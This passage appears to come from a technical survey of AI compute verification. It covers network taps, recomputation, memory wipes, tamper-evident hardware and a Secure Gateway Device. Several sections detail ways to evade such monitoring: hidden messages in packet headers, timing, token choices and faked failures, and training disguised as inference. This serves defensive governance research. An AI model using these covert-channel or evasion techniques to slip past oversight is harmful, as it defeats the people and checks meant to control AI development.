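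The verifier can do better by judging each answer separately, if the answers are long enough. It can also ask the provider to record the type of GPU, the software version and how it grouped requests, and then repeat the work under the same conditions. This makes the differences smaller, so the verifier can use a tighter tolerance. Some software removes the differences altogether by fixing the order of additions, but it usually runs more slowly. Fixing the order becomes more attractive when a verifier wants to recompute the work of a whole data centre. FlashProve avoids the differences by using integers, which give the same sum in any order.

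### Tying a safety test to the model in use

A proof of origin refers to a commitment, which is just a string of characters. If a provider commits to its cheap model and calls it the flagship, every proof will still pass. If the model is open, the customer can calculate the commitment from the published weights. If the model is secret, somebody has to establish what the committed weights can do.

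An attestable audit runs a test inside a trusted execution environment. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the tester supplies encrypted questions. The attested program decrypts both, runs the test and produces a signed statement containing a commitment to the weights, a hash of the test and the score. Neither party sees the other's secret, which also addresses Harack's concern about developers who train a model for the test.

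Customers can then check their answers against the same commitment. If the provider changes even one weight, it needs a new commitment, and the old score no longer applies. A rival could use the same method to check a developer's promise that its in-house research uses only models that have passed agreed tests, but the check would cover only the work that the developer declares.

The audit has to cover the version that customers use. A score for the original floating-point weights would not apply to an integer version, which has different weights and may behave differently. The provider's hidden instructions and filters can also change how a model behaves, so the statement should include their hashes. The audit also depends on the hardware that signs it, which is a good reason to conduct the audit at a neutral site.

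The commitment ensures that customers get the model that was tested, but the score is only as informative as the test. A model can do well on a thousand questions about dangerous chemistry and still help somebody who asks in a way the tester never thought of.

### Auditing paid fine-tuning

Suppose the law firm pays a provider to fine-tune a secret model, or train it further, on the firm's own documents. The provider could train on the documents once instead of the three times it charged for, start from a smaller model, or train only a few of the weights. The result might still sound more like a lawyer than before, so the firm would have trouble telling whether it got what it paid for.

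Each step of a simple form of training follows from the one before:

w_new = w_old − η × g

Here g is the direction of change calculated from the current weights and the next batch of documents, and η sets the step size. Anyone who knows the starting weights, the documents and the settings can repeat any stretch of the training.

The provider could divide the job into 100 segments and commit to the weights at the start and end of each, along with the settings and the order of the documents. The firm has the documents, so it can hash them itself and confirm that the provider committed to the right ones. After the training, the firm picks 10 segments at random. An auditor or an attested program reruns them and checks that the resulting weights match the committed end weights, within a tolerance for rounding. If the provider had skipped 20 segments, the check would have about a 90% chance of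 catching it. The reruns would add about 10% to the cost of the training.

Short segments help because rounding differences grow with every step, but they require more saved copies of the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, 100 copies take up 14 TB, and the training software's working data can take several times as much. Much less storage is needed if the provider trains only a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged, as many fine-tuning services do. The firm should then agree to that method in advance, because a provider could also use it to do less work than promised.

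The last commitment identifies the finished model. The firm can use it as the reference for later fingerprints or proofs to check that the provider answers its questions with the model the firm paid to have trained.

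## Recording and recomputing a data centre's work

Suppose the developer with 100,000 declared chips says that 80,000 of them run only finished models from an agreed list. Its rival could request attestation from those chips, but the developer owns the servers and could open them to forge the reports. The rival could also ask for proofs, but a proof of one answer doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. Another approach needs no access to the chips. A data centre has to take in prompts and send out answers, so both sides can agree to fingerprint all the traffic on its cables. The rival later picks some of that traffic at random, and a computer repeats the work to check whether an approved model produced it.

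*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives a detailed design of this kind. Naci Cankaya works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and asks readers to find mistakes in the paper, which is a working draft. The design is for the hardest case, in which two hostile states each control all their own AI companies. The equipment is meant to fit existing data centres and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors.

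### From the cable to a fingerprint

The design divides a data centre into units with very few connections to the outside. For inference, a unit can be a group of a few hundred chips, because all the chips that work together on one answer fit inside it. Inspectors check the wiring and guards watch the perimeter, so that everything the unit sends or receives has to pass through a monitored link. That includes prompts, answers, model files and the engineers' commands.

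A network tap on this link copies the traffic without taking part in it. On optical fibre, the splitter can be just two strands of glass fused together so that the light divides between them. Electronics behind the splitter group the copied packets, the small pieces in which networks send data, and hash each group as it passes. The tap cannot interpret what the packets contain. Cankaya wants it to run no software, because a device that can only hash gives an attacker little to exploit.

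Both sides receive the hashes. These are commitments, so they don't reveal the content to the verifier, but the developer can't later change its account of what went through the cable. The developer hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent out only the hashes. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each side records when a hash arrives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which mutually distrusting processors double-check the hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

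The developer keeps the traffic itself, in readable form, inside the data centre. It also writes a manifest that labels each run of hashes, for example as the answer to a certain request or as a file download. The verifier uses these labels to ask for whole objects rather than arbitrary slices of data. It doesn't have to trust the manifest, because it can discover a false label if it happens to pick that object.

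Taps of this kind are cheap if they sit only at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that their upfront cost is below 0.01% of the data centre's. This assumes that the total traffic is at most about 100 times what customers' prompts and answers require, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question.

Like the records that FlashProve needs, the stored traffic conflicts with a promise to delete the law firm's prompts. In Cankaya's design, no readable text leaves the building, which may satisfy a contract that forbids disclosure but not one that forbids storage. The verifier could draw its sample every day and let the developer delete the rest. But verifiers could not then recheck the deleted records with better software, which Cankaya wants them to be able to do so that anyone who cheats has to evade future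 tools too.

### Opening a random sample

To start a check, the verifier sends a list of randomly chosen hashes down a one-way link into a sealed room in the data centre. The room has no connection to any other network and may need only three racks of servers. For each hash, the developer has to supply the matching traffic, the manifest entry, and a few facts about how the unit produced the answer, such as the chip type, software version and batch size. Without those facts, rounding could make two honest runs give different answers.

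Computers in the room hash the traffic again and compare the result with the commitment. They reassemble the packets into a prompt and an answer, run the declared model on the prompt under the recorded conditions, and check whether it gives the same answer. They also check that the model is on the approved list. Each side relies on its own computers in the room, and nothing leaves until all of them produce the same result. If they find no problem, only the hashes they have checked leave the room. The verifier never sees the prompt, the answer or the weights.

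A developer that can't produce traffic to match a hash fails the check outright. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret. The developer may have used another model, but somebody may have recorded the wrong software version, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room produce different results from each other, they release nothing. Both cases lead to an investigation. A computer could also be rigged to fail as a way of sending out one bit of information, so the parties have to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate.

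The same room could check what people did with a model. Cankaya would like to use AI inspectors that read the sampled traffic to enforce a list of forbidden uses, such as covert influence campaigns. This is much harder than checking a model against a list of approved models. Commenters on the draft objected that AI inspectors will raise many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among them until the verifier learned to dismiss them. If the inspectors wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10,000 samples a day, the verifier would have ten false alarms a day to investigate, and a real violation might look just like them. Cankaya writes that the parties need a procedure for telling malice from malfunction, but doesn't supply one. The AI inspectors aren't needed to answer the rival's original question of whether the chips run only approved models.

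### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would take about as much computing as the data centre itself, so the verifier has to settle for a sample. The formula for opening random steps of a trace applies to records too. If a share f of them is false and the verifier checks k, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Cankaya gives the results for several sample sizes:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
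|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, so larger data centres need to have a smaller share of their work checked.

This also makes slow methods practical. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs of the sampled requests if such proofs matured into the better choice. In one example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, and a proof system needs 803 seconds of one chip's time to prove each request to a fairly small model. A developer that set aside 100 chips, 0.05% of the fleet, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed in a day, this would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that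 day's requests were false. FlashProve needs about 9 seconds for each request in a large batch, so two chips could prove as many requests, though only short ones.

A patient cheat might hope to escape by cheating very slowly. Suppose the developer wants to hide a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP among its customers' requests on those 200,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the fleet can do about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the hidden run amounts to 1.45 days of its total work. If every record stands for the same amount of computing and the verifier checks k records a day, the number of false ones it can expect to draw before the run is finished is

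1.45 × k

The chance of catching the run is the same whether the developer takes a week or a year, because a slower run puts fewer false records in each day's sample but is sampled on more days. Even three checks a day would give a 99% chance of catching it. A verifier that wants to stop the run before the developer has gained much from it needs more checks a day.

These results depend on conditions that a cheating developer would try to break. As with a sample of proofs, the draw has to be unpredictable and come after the developer has committed to the records. Each check also has to find any fault in the record it examines. If it finds a fault only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching a developer with 1% false records, instead of 95%. The developer also mustn't control what counts as one record. A commenter on Cankaya's draft thought that the prover could exploit its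 influence over how work is divided among hashes. For example, the developer could put a whole forbidden job into one enormous record and leave millions of small ones honest. Sampling in proportion to the amount of data or computing, rather than the number of records, would make that trick much less useful.

The sampling formula also says nothing about work that left no record at all.

### Wiping the memory

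Taps record only what crosses the cable. Between two requests, the chips could train a model whose weights never leave the machines, and the traffic would look normal. That training could still be useful to someone outside, because radio signals or small changes in power consumption can carry data past a tap. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to stop them entirely. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years to get out, but a page of notes on a better training method would take less than a minute.

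A memory wipe limits the data that the machines can accumulate. The verifier has the developer fill all the memory with incompressible data, then requests pieces from random locations and allows very little time for the reply. A developer that had kept something else in part of the memory wouldn't have the pieces that belong there. After the wipe, the machines load approved files and resume operation.

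Sending in enough random data takes a while. A rack can hold about 500 TB, and a link of 400 gigabits a second would need almost three hours to fill it. In the tests that Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes, the machine generates the data itself from a short seed. It gives each location n a label

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), L(p₂), …)

where H is a hash function and p₁, p₂ and so on are earlier locations that the design assigns to n. The verifier can work out the labels it intends to ask for without storing the rest.

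A cheat could leave the memory free and calculate labels only on request, so the design uses only labels that take a long time to recreate. Amodo's processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply. Recreating a missing label took at least 65,536 hashes, so a cheat using that processor would answer too late. A cheat with a faster processor might answer in time, so the verifier has to know what hardware it is checking.

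How long a wipe takes depends heavily on whether it includes the disks. Amodo Design estimates that completely wiping a system built around Nvidia's GB200 chips, with 15 TB of disk storage, could take over 24 hours. It extrapolated this from a single 1 TB drive, which was supposed to write 4,000 MB a second but averaged about 160 after its fast cache filled up. Amodo estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in a rack, would take 43 minutes without the disks, a figure it scaled up from tests with H200 chips.

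A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of the machines' time, which a developer might accept. A 24-hour wipe would take up 14% even if done only once a week. A faster variant therefore moves the disks out of the racks, wipes only the remaining memory and reloads approved models from a central store. The 43-minute result supports this idea for one tray, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a full rack. Amodo intends to study what such a data centre would look like and whether writing to several disks at once would help.

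The developer also has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, because it could otherwise move the data to another machine and bring it back afterwards. Network switches have their own memory, and Amodo is still asking how to wipe it. The wiping program needs some memory to run in, which Amodo expects to reduce to less than 1 GiB. That could hold a model with about a billion parameters, but not one close to the frontier. Disks are harder to wipe completely, because they keep spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach.

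### How Plan A combines the tools

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is subtitled "Plan A" because it describes what the group recommends rather than what it predicts. These methods are central to the agreement. Monitored data centres at first run only approved models and do no training, and verified training begins later.

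Plan A would first remove one of the two networks that the racks in an AI data centre usually share, and limit traffic on the other. The removed network is very fast and carries intermediate results between racks, mainly for training. The remaining one carries prompts, answers and files. If the limit were 10 MB a second for each rack, a rack could still transfer roughly 2.5 million tokens of text every second. But during training, racks have to exchange gradients, the lists of proposed changes to the model's parameters. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, a single exchange at this speed would take more than a day, whereas a normal training run makes one every few seconds.

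Taps, reruns and wipes would deal with what still gets through. The reruns use only weights and software from an approved list, so an answer from any other model should not match the rerun. Someone could still secretly train a model on a single rack for a few hours, but they would have to get the results out through the traffic limit before the next wipe erased them.

The traffic limit alone may be weaker than it looks, because researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In these methods, each rack trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally sends out a compressed update. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with updates compressed 146-fold and exchanged every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion parameters and each step took ten seconds, a rack would spend about 46 minutes sending data for every 5 minutes of computing. The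 limit would then make training about ten times slower but wouldn't stop it. However, Covenant-72B used only 20 copies, and the method may not work as well with the thousands a large data centre would need.

Under the plan's optimistic estimate, only 0.1% of the world's AI computing power would escape monitoring. To make the monitored chips no more useful for secret training than these hidden ones, the measures would have to slow such training on them about a thousandfold. A tenfold slowdown is far less than that, so the wipes and reruns would have to provide most of the reduction.

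The limit also hinders some legitimate services. Text takes very little bandwidth, but a service that generates video, or an agent that watches a computer screen, needs far more. If the parties raised the limit for these services, a developer could use the extra bandwidth for model updates. The parties could instead put video services on separate racks with closer supervision, but this would make the agreement more complicated.

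### Pilots and missing parts

Network taps are ordinary equipment in other industries. Cankaya mentions that Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange, and that about 100 American service providers have probes for court-ordered surveillance. Those companies have little reason to defeat their own taps, but a developer with a secret training run would have a reason to do so.

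Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It compares the reruns using DiFR, a statistical test that tolerates harmless rounding differences but can detect changes such as storing the weights with fewer digits. The company is also working separately on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to attack the system, has authority over the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The team's results should be more informative than a demonstration by the company that built the equipment.

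Some parts of the design don't exist yet. It needs a device that removes hidden messages from live traffic, and the most advanced one Cankaya found is a reprogrammed network switch. A treaty would probably need a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody has made. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart, which could make governments more willing to sign.

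### The dispute over checking inference first

Much of this work aims to show that chips do only inference. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) contrasts this with training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui accepts that verifying inference could help support a coordinated global pause and that verifying training is arguably harder, but questions how much of the field's effort should go into the easier problem.

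The case for starting with inference is mostly practical. A unit that answers prompts can be small, with cheap taps at its edge. A training run may fill a cluster, so the verifier has to enclose the whole cluster or tap the fast links inside it, where the traffic is much heavier. Runs that span several data centres are even harder to verify. Cankaya suggests tapping the links between them and sampling at random, so that the developer can't predict which link the verifier will check or when.

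Inference is also easier to repeat than training. The approved weights stay the same, so the sealed room can rerun any request in isolation, whereas each step of training starts from weights that the previous step changed. One commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that exact reruns would force developers to re-engineer all their software. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the commenter then conceded the point for inference but not for training. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

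Lui worries that these tools suit only some agreements. If every developer stops training, it is enough to show that the monitored chips run only inference. If developers agree to train more slowly, or to stay below a cap, a tool that can only detect whether training is happening is of little use on the chips where training is allowed. Governments may well prefer an agreement of this second kind, and the field would then have prepared for a different one. Lui isn't asking researchers to abandon inference checks or to go straight to training. Supporters can reply that taps, commitments and sealed rooms are useful for checking both inference and training, which is true of much of the equipment. But taps for the fast internal links and methods for rerunning training need work of their own, and leaving that work until negotiators ask for it would be risky.

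Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that current prototypes would probably be ineffective because they work mainly by restricting communication between servers, and reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, needs little of it. The 80,000 chips could produce millions of attempts at programming problems with an approved model, and every record would be genuine. The developer could then use the successful attempts to train a better model on other chips, including undeclared ones.

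Reruns partly answer this objection. Reinforcement learning works best if the improved model makes the next round of attempts, but if the monitored chips ran that model, its answers wouldn't match a rerun with the approved weights. The developer would have to keep training on the old model's attempts, which should become less useful as the new model improves. Those attempts could still help somewhat, and neither taps nor reruns would prevent that, because the agreement allows the developer to run the old model.

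Approved models can also do AI research. During a pause on training, a developer could have thousands of agents work on better algorithms to use when the pause ends. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors audit whether the jobs that use the most computing power serve research into more capable AI. They could also limit how long agents work on their own and monitor how much computing power a company uses for internal inference.

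An audit of a job's purpose faces the same problem as Cankaya's AI inspectors, because research on making models safer can look much like research on making them more capable. A limit on internal inference should be easier to check, because the tapped records show how much work the chips did and the manifest lists who it was for. But a developer could disguise its own agents as customers, and every rerun would still match. The verifier would have to compare the manifest with evidence from outside the data centre, such as the company's sales records.

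## Checking equipment that both sides can trust

Somebody has to supply the taps, the sealed rooms and the chips that sign reports. Suppose developer A promises to cap its training, and developer B wants to monitor A's data centre. If A supplies the monitoring device, B will suspect that A has rigged it to miss a secret training run. If B supplies it, A will suspect that it copies A's model weights. When both have promised a cap, the same problem arises at B's data centre with the roles reversed. They need two-way visibility, meaning that each party can inspect the other and both can inspect the checking equipment.

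### Why a neutral chip maker doesn't settle it

A and B could buy the device from a company that neither controls, but they would have to trust that company about what is inside. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. An inspector might photograph one layer, strip it off and photograph the next, but couldn't prove that any other chip from the same batch was identical. Inspectors could watch the factory instead, but companies such as TSMC and Nvidia would probably resist, because their lead depends partly on trade secrets.

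A 2026 survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Later updates cannot repair a chip sabotaged in the factory.

A published design can also hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers. Many people suspect that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, deliberately weakened it.

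Testing a random sample of devices is more likely to catch attacks that need many rigged devices. If inspectors examine 1 in every 1,000 devices, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one rigged device if there are 1,000, but only a 1% chance if there are ten. Hiding a large training run takes many rigged devices, whereas Aarne and Petrie think one may be enough to smuggle out a model.

### Simple parts and open designs

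A device that only hashes traffic doesn't need the most advanced chips. Inspectors can image chips that have one layer and much larger transistors. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could make these simpler chips together in an older factory. Cankaya and colleagues would use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner configures after manufacture. A saboteur in the factory can't easily target the circuit because it hasn't been designed yet.

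An open design lets outsiders look for flaws too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the work could start from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. For the most sensitive parts, they propose that engineers from both sides design something new and justify every choice to each other. Anyone who wanted to add an odd feature to deceive the other side would then have to explain it to that side's engineers.

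The simplest part is the passive optical splitter, the fused glass used in network taps. It has no memory and runs no program. If A puts one on the fibre from the device to B, A gets a copy of everything B receives. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops A from using that connection to interfere with B's signal.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

Some checking equipment needs random numbers, and whoever supplies them could hide a message in them. A coin-flip protocol lets two parties who don't trust each other generate a random number together.

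1. A secretly picks 10110010, and B secretly picks 01101100.
2. Each adds a long random string to its number and sends the other a commitment to the result.
3. Both reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's commitment.
4. They compare the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. The result is 11011110.

If either party picked its number at random, the result is random, whatever the other did. The commitments are essential because if B could see A's number before choosing its own, it could get any result it wanted. For example, it could copy A's number to get 00000000.

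Whoever reveals second can still cheat by working out the result first and refusing to go on if it is inconvenient, so the agreement has to count a refusal as a failure. Cankaya and colleagues propose making the numbers in bulk, before the equipment needs them, and using them in a fixed order, so that the protocol wouldn't slow the traffic.

A and B could use the same method to choose which of A's records to recompute. Neither could steer the choice, and A couldn't infer B's suspicions from it. But B couldn't follow up a tip about a particular day, so it would probably want to choose a few records itself.

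### A processor from each side

Where a task needs a real processor, each side can supply one. In Aarne and Petrie's version, all data passes through two chips built to the same specification, one from each side, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one chip is then useless unless the other has the same backdoor. Outsiders can trust the pair as long as they believe the two sides aren't colluding. If one chip adds 5% to the cost of the hardware, two might add 10%, which Aarne and Petrie think would be tolerable.

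B could sabotage this arrangement by programming its chip to disagree at a bad moment, which would halt A's data centre. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using three processors and a majority vote, so that one faulty or hostile chip can't stop the work. Harack and colleagues would get the third processor from a credible outsider and alert everyone to any mismatch. In their version, all three systems hash the traffic, but only A's keeps a readable copy.

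Both sides also have to trust the device that compares the outputs. This comparator can be very simple, but somebody could still tamper with it. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different side.

### Enclosures that show tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure must show an inspector that somebody has broken in, but it doesn't have to keep attackers out. One design embeds a mesh of fine wires in the walls and derives a secret key from the mesh's exact electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes those properties and destroys the key, so the device can no longer sign valid reports. A tamper-responsive enclosure also wipes or disables the equipment when its sensors detect a break-in.

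The best commercial enclosures protect small security processors. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and no public report that anyone had broken them, but they think a state could probably break even the best enclosures available. AI chips are harder to enclose because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that carries the heat away has to flow through the enclosure's walls.

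A larger enclosure, up to a whole data centre, is easier to build. But the more chips it holds, the more often somebody has to open it to repair one, and each repair is a chance to tamper. An enclosure around a single chip needs few repairs, but designers have to adapt it to every new type of chip.

Cameras can cover what the seals miss. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes combining tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders could access with attestation for an entire data centre. Aarne says much of the technology exists, but nobody can write an agreement around it until there are precise standards.

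### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues combine many of these parts in the Secure Gateway Device, which would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. Data centres often decrypt incoming traffic at this edge, and the device would go just inside the point of decryption, where it can handle readable text.

When A's data centre sends an answer to a customer, the answer travels in packets. Each packet has a header with addresses and other numbers that computers use to keep track of the connection. A can choose some of those numbers freely, so it could hide a message in them. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, which is enough to carry almost 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, even one hidden bit per connection adds up to about 10 MB a day.

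The device overwrites these numbers with the results of coin flips and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer. The new numbers must be unpredictable, because an attacker who guessed them could hijack the connection. Both sides use splitters to check that the device has inserted the agreed numbers.

A could also send a message through timing, with a short gap between packets for 0 and a long gap for 1. The device therefore collects packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. A can still vary how many packets it sends. On a 100-gigabit link, a 10-millisecond buffer can hold up to 625,000 small packets, so the number in each batch could carry about 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The design deals with both by fixing the number of packets from each connection and the order in which the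 connections take turns.

A processor that B trusts then hashes the contents in groups and sends the hashes to B on a separate fibre. A receives a copy of the hashes through a splitter and checks that only the correct ones have gone out. A's equipment controls when each hash leaves, to keep B's processor from hiding messages in the timing. B's processor checks through another splitter that A's equipment hasn't altered the hashes. Each side relies only on its own processors and on the optics.

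Small groups would be risky for A. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, B could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary in the same wrapper and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could recover almost any meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

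The largest remaining leak is in the answers themselves. A model often has several good choices for the next word, and A could use the choice to encode a message. Reruns that allow for rounding differences would still leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, a 1 TB model could leak in less than three days. This assumes that A controls every answer and runs the chips at full capacity, but even a hundredth of that rate would be serious. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The gateway therefore depends heavily on exact reruns, which would prevent A from choosing between words.

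Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. An FPGA with ample capacity for the hashing costs about $4,000 or less. They don't price a full installation. Using deliberately wasteful assumptions, they estimate that the disks to store a year of readable traffic from 100,000 GPUs would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

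The device exists only as a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. A single 100-gigabit link is about 2,500 times faster. Other researchers have already built hardware that cleans up headers and timing at 100 gigabits a second, which makes this gap less worrying.

### A checker beside every chip

The gateway checks what crosses the edge of a data centre. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a checker beside the AI chips. Petrie and Aarne developed the proposal for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Its two main parts are an auditable guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure around both.

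In the strongest design, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The parties then don't have to trust the inside of the AI chip, which neither can inspect. The guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data and controls which other chips get the key. If an agreement limited a cluster to 1,000 chips, the processors could share keys only among them, and any other chip couldn't read the data. At the end of a job, the processor could sign a certificate that the work followed the rules, without revealing the model.

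A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the processor only reports on past work. If the processor also has to prevent forbidden work, the owner might remove it, so the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before the owner can do that. One option is to use capacitors that destroy the chip with a voltage surge.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to add a guarantee processor, because much of the traffic between servers already passes through it and it can be replaced. They estimate that a serious development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, and that a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years. If chip makers built the system into new chips instead, those chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in frontier work.

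### Who controls the rules

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues instead proposes that both sides inspect the hardware and code in A's data centre, then monitor the site for tampering. A's machines would produce commitments to their work, either through attestation on existing chips or through new network equipment. A neutral data centre, also inspected by both sides, would check the hidden data against those commitments.

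| Approach | Readiness | Who has power over A's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya and colleagues, gateway | Design and simulation, with a demonstration possible in months | A, although all its traffic depends on the gateway |
| Harack and colleagues, attested chips | Chips on sale, but not secure enough against a state without inspection and monitoring | A |
| Harack and colleagues, network equipment | Perhaps months to build and install the equipment, with open questions about large-scale use | A |
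| Petrie and Aarne, flexHEG | One to eight years, depending on the version | A if the system only reports, or whoever signs the updates if it enforces rules |

AI changes so quickly that any fixed rule will soon be out of date, so chips need a way to accept new ones. In flexHEG, n parties can hold signing keys, and a chip accepts a new rule only if k of them have signed it. Any n − k + 1 of them can block a change. With five parties and four required signatures, any two can block a change. If A and B are the only parties, requiring one signature lets either rewrite the rules alone, and requiring two gives each a veto.

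A veto could leave one side exposed. If A secretly found an inexpensive way to defeat the enclosures, it could refuse to sign the repair. B's chips would then go on enforcing the rules while A used its own chips however it wanted. Aarne and Petrie think that this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. They think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because B could drop its own limits as soon as it caught A.

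Owners could also refuse to install updates, so the designers suggest that chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. A three-month licence would let an owner ignore an update for up to three months. A shorter one would shorten that delay but let the issuer switch off a chip sooner for reasons unrelated to safety. To limit such abuse, the chips could always permit small jobs or certain approved models, but then nobody could fix a flaw in that exception without the owner's cooperation.

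The Oxford approach mostly avoids this problem because A keeps control of its own hardware and data. However, it includes an optional lock that keeps a finished model encrypted until both sides supply a key. B could withhold its key and stop A from using a model that A had spent heavily to train. If A and B only want to know whether the other is keeping a promise, they probably don't need to give each other that power.

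### Can seeing a rival make a race more dangerous?

Better equipment would let rivals learn more about each other, but that isn't obviously safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which such information can make a disaster more likely.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can improve its chances by lowering s. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

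Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to go just below s − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

A close race is dangerous because both teams know it is close. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the runner-up from trying, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. With e = 1 and a lead of Δ = 0.2, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

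The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but developers can't choose it. They test their own models, and anyone can try a rival's model after its release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a more recent model of an AI race, assumes that rivals can observe a developer's internal capabilities after a delay. The realistic choice is therefore somewhere between the last two columns. The difference between them is smaller, and either can be safer. In the bottom row, teams that are less hostile and can gain a lot by cutting corners are safer when they see each other's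 capabilities.

The model also leaves out agreements between teams. Each team chooses its own safety level, and no team can promise to be careful and prove that it is keeping the promise. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and that coordination might let teams escape the race to the bottom.

### Showing the limit and nothing else

In the model, the dangerous information is about capability, but verification could reveal information about safety instead. If A and B could each verify that the other kept s at 0.9 or higher, neither could secretly go lower to get ahead, and the chance of disaster would be at most 10%. This goes beyond the original analysis of the model and requires a check on the precautions that actually prevent disasters.

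A and B could instead promise to keep their training compute below a cap. If each proves only that it is below the cap, neither learns the other's exact total or how good its methods are. But if everyone assumes that both are training right up to the cap, each may conclude that the other is close behind. In the race model, this is when the leader cuts safety most. A cap avoids this problem if it is low enough that nobody can win the race under it. Otherwise, the parties also need safety rules.

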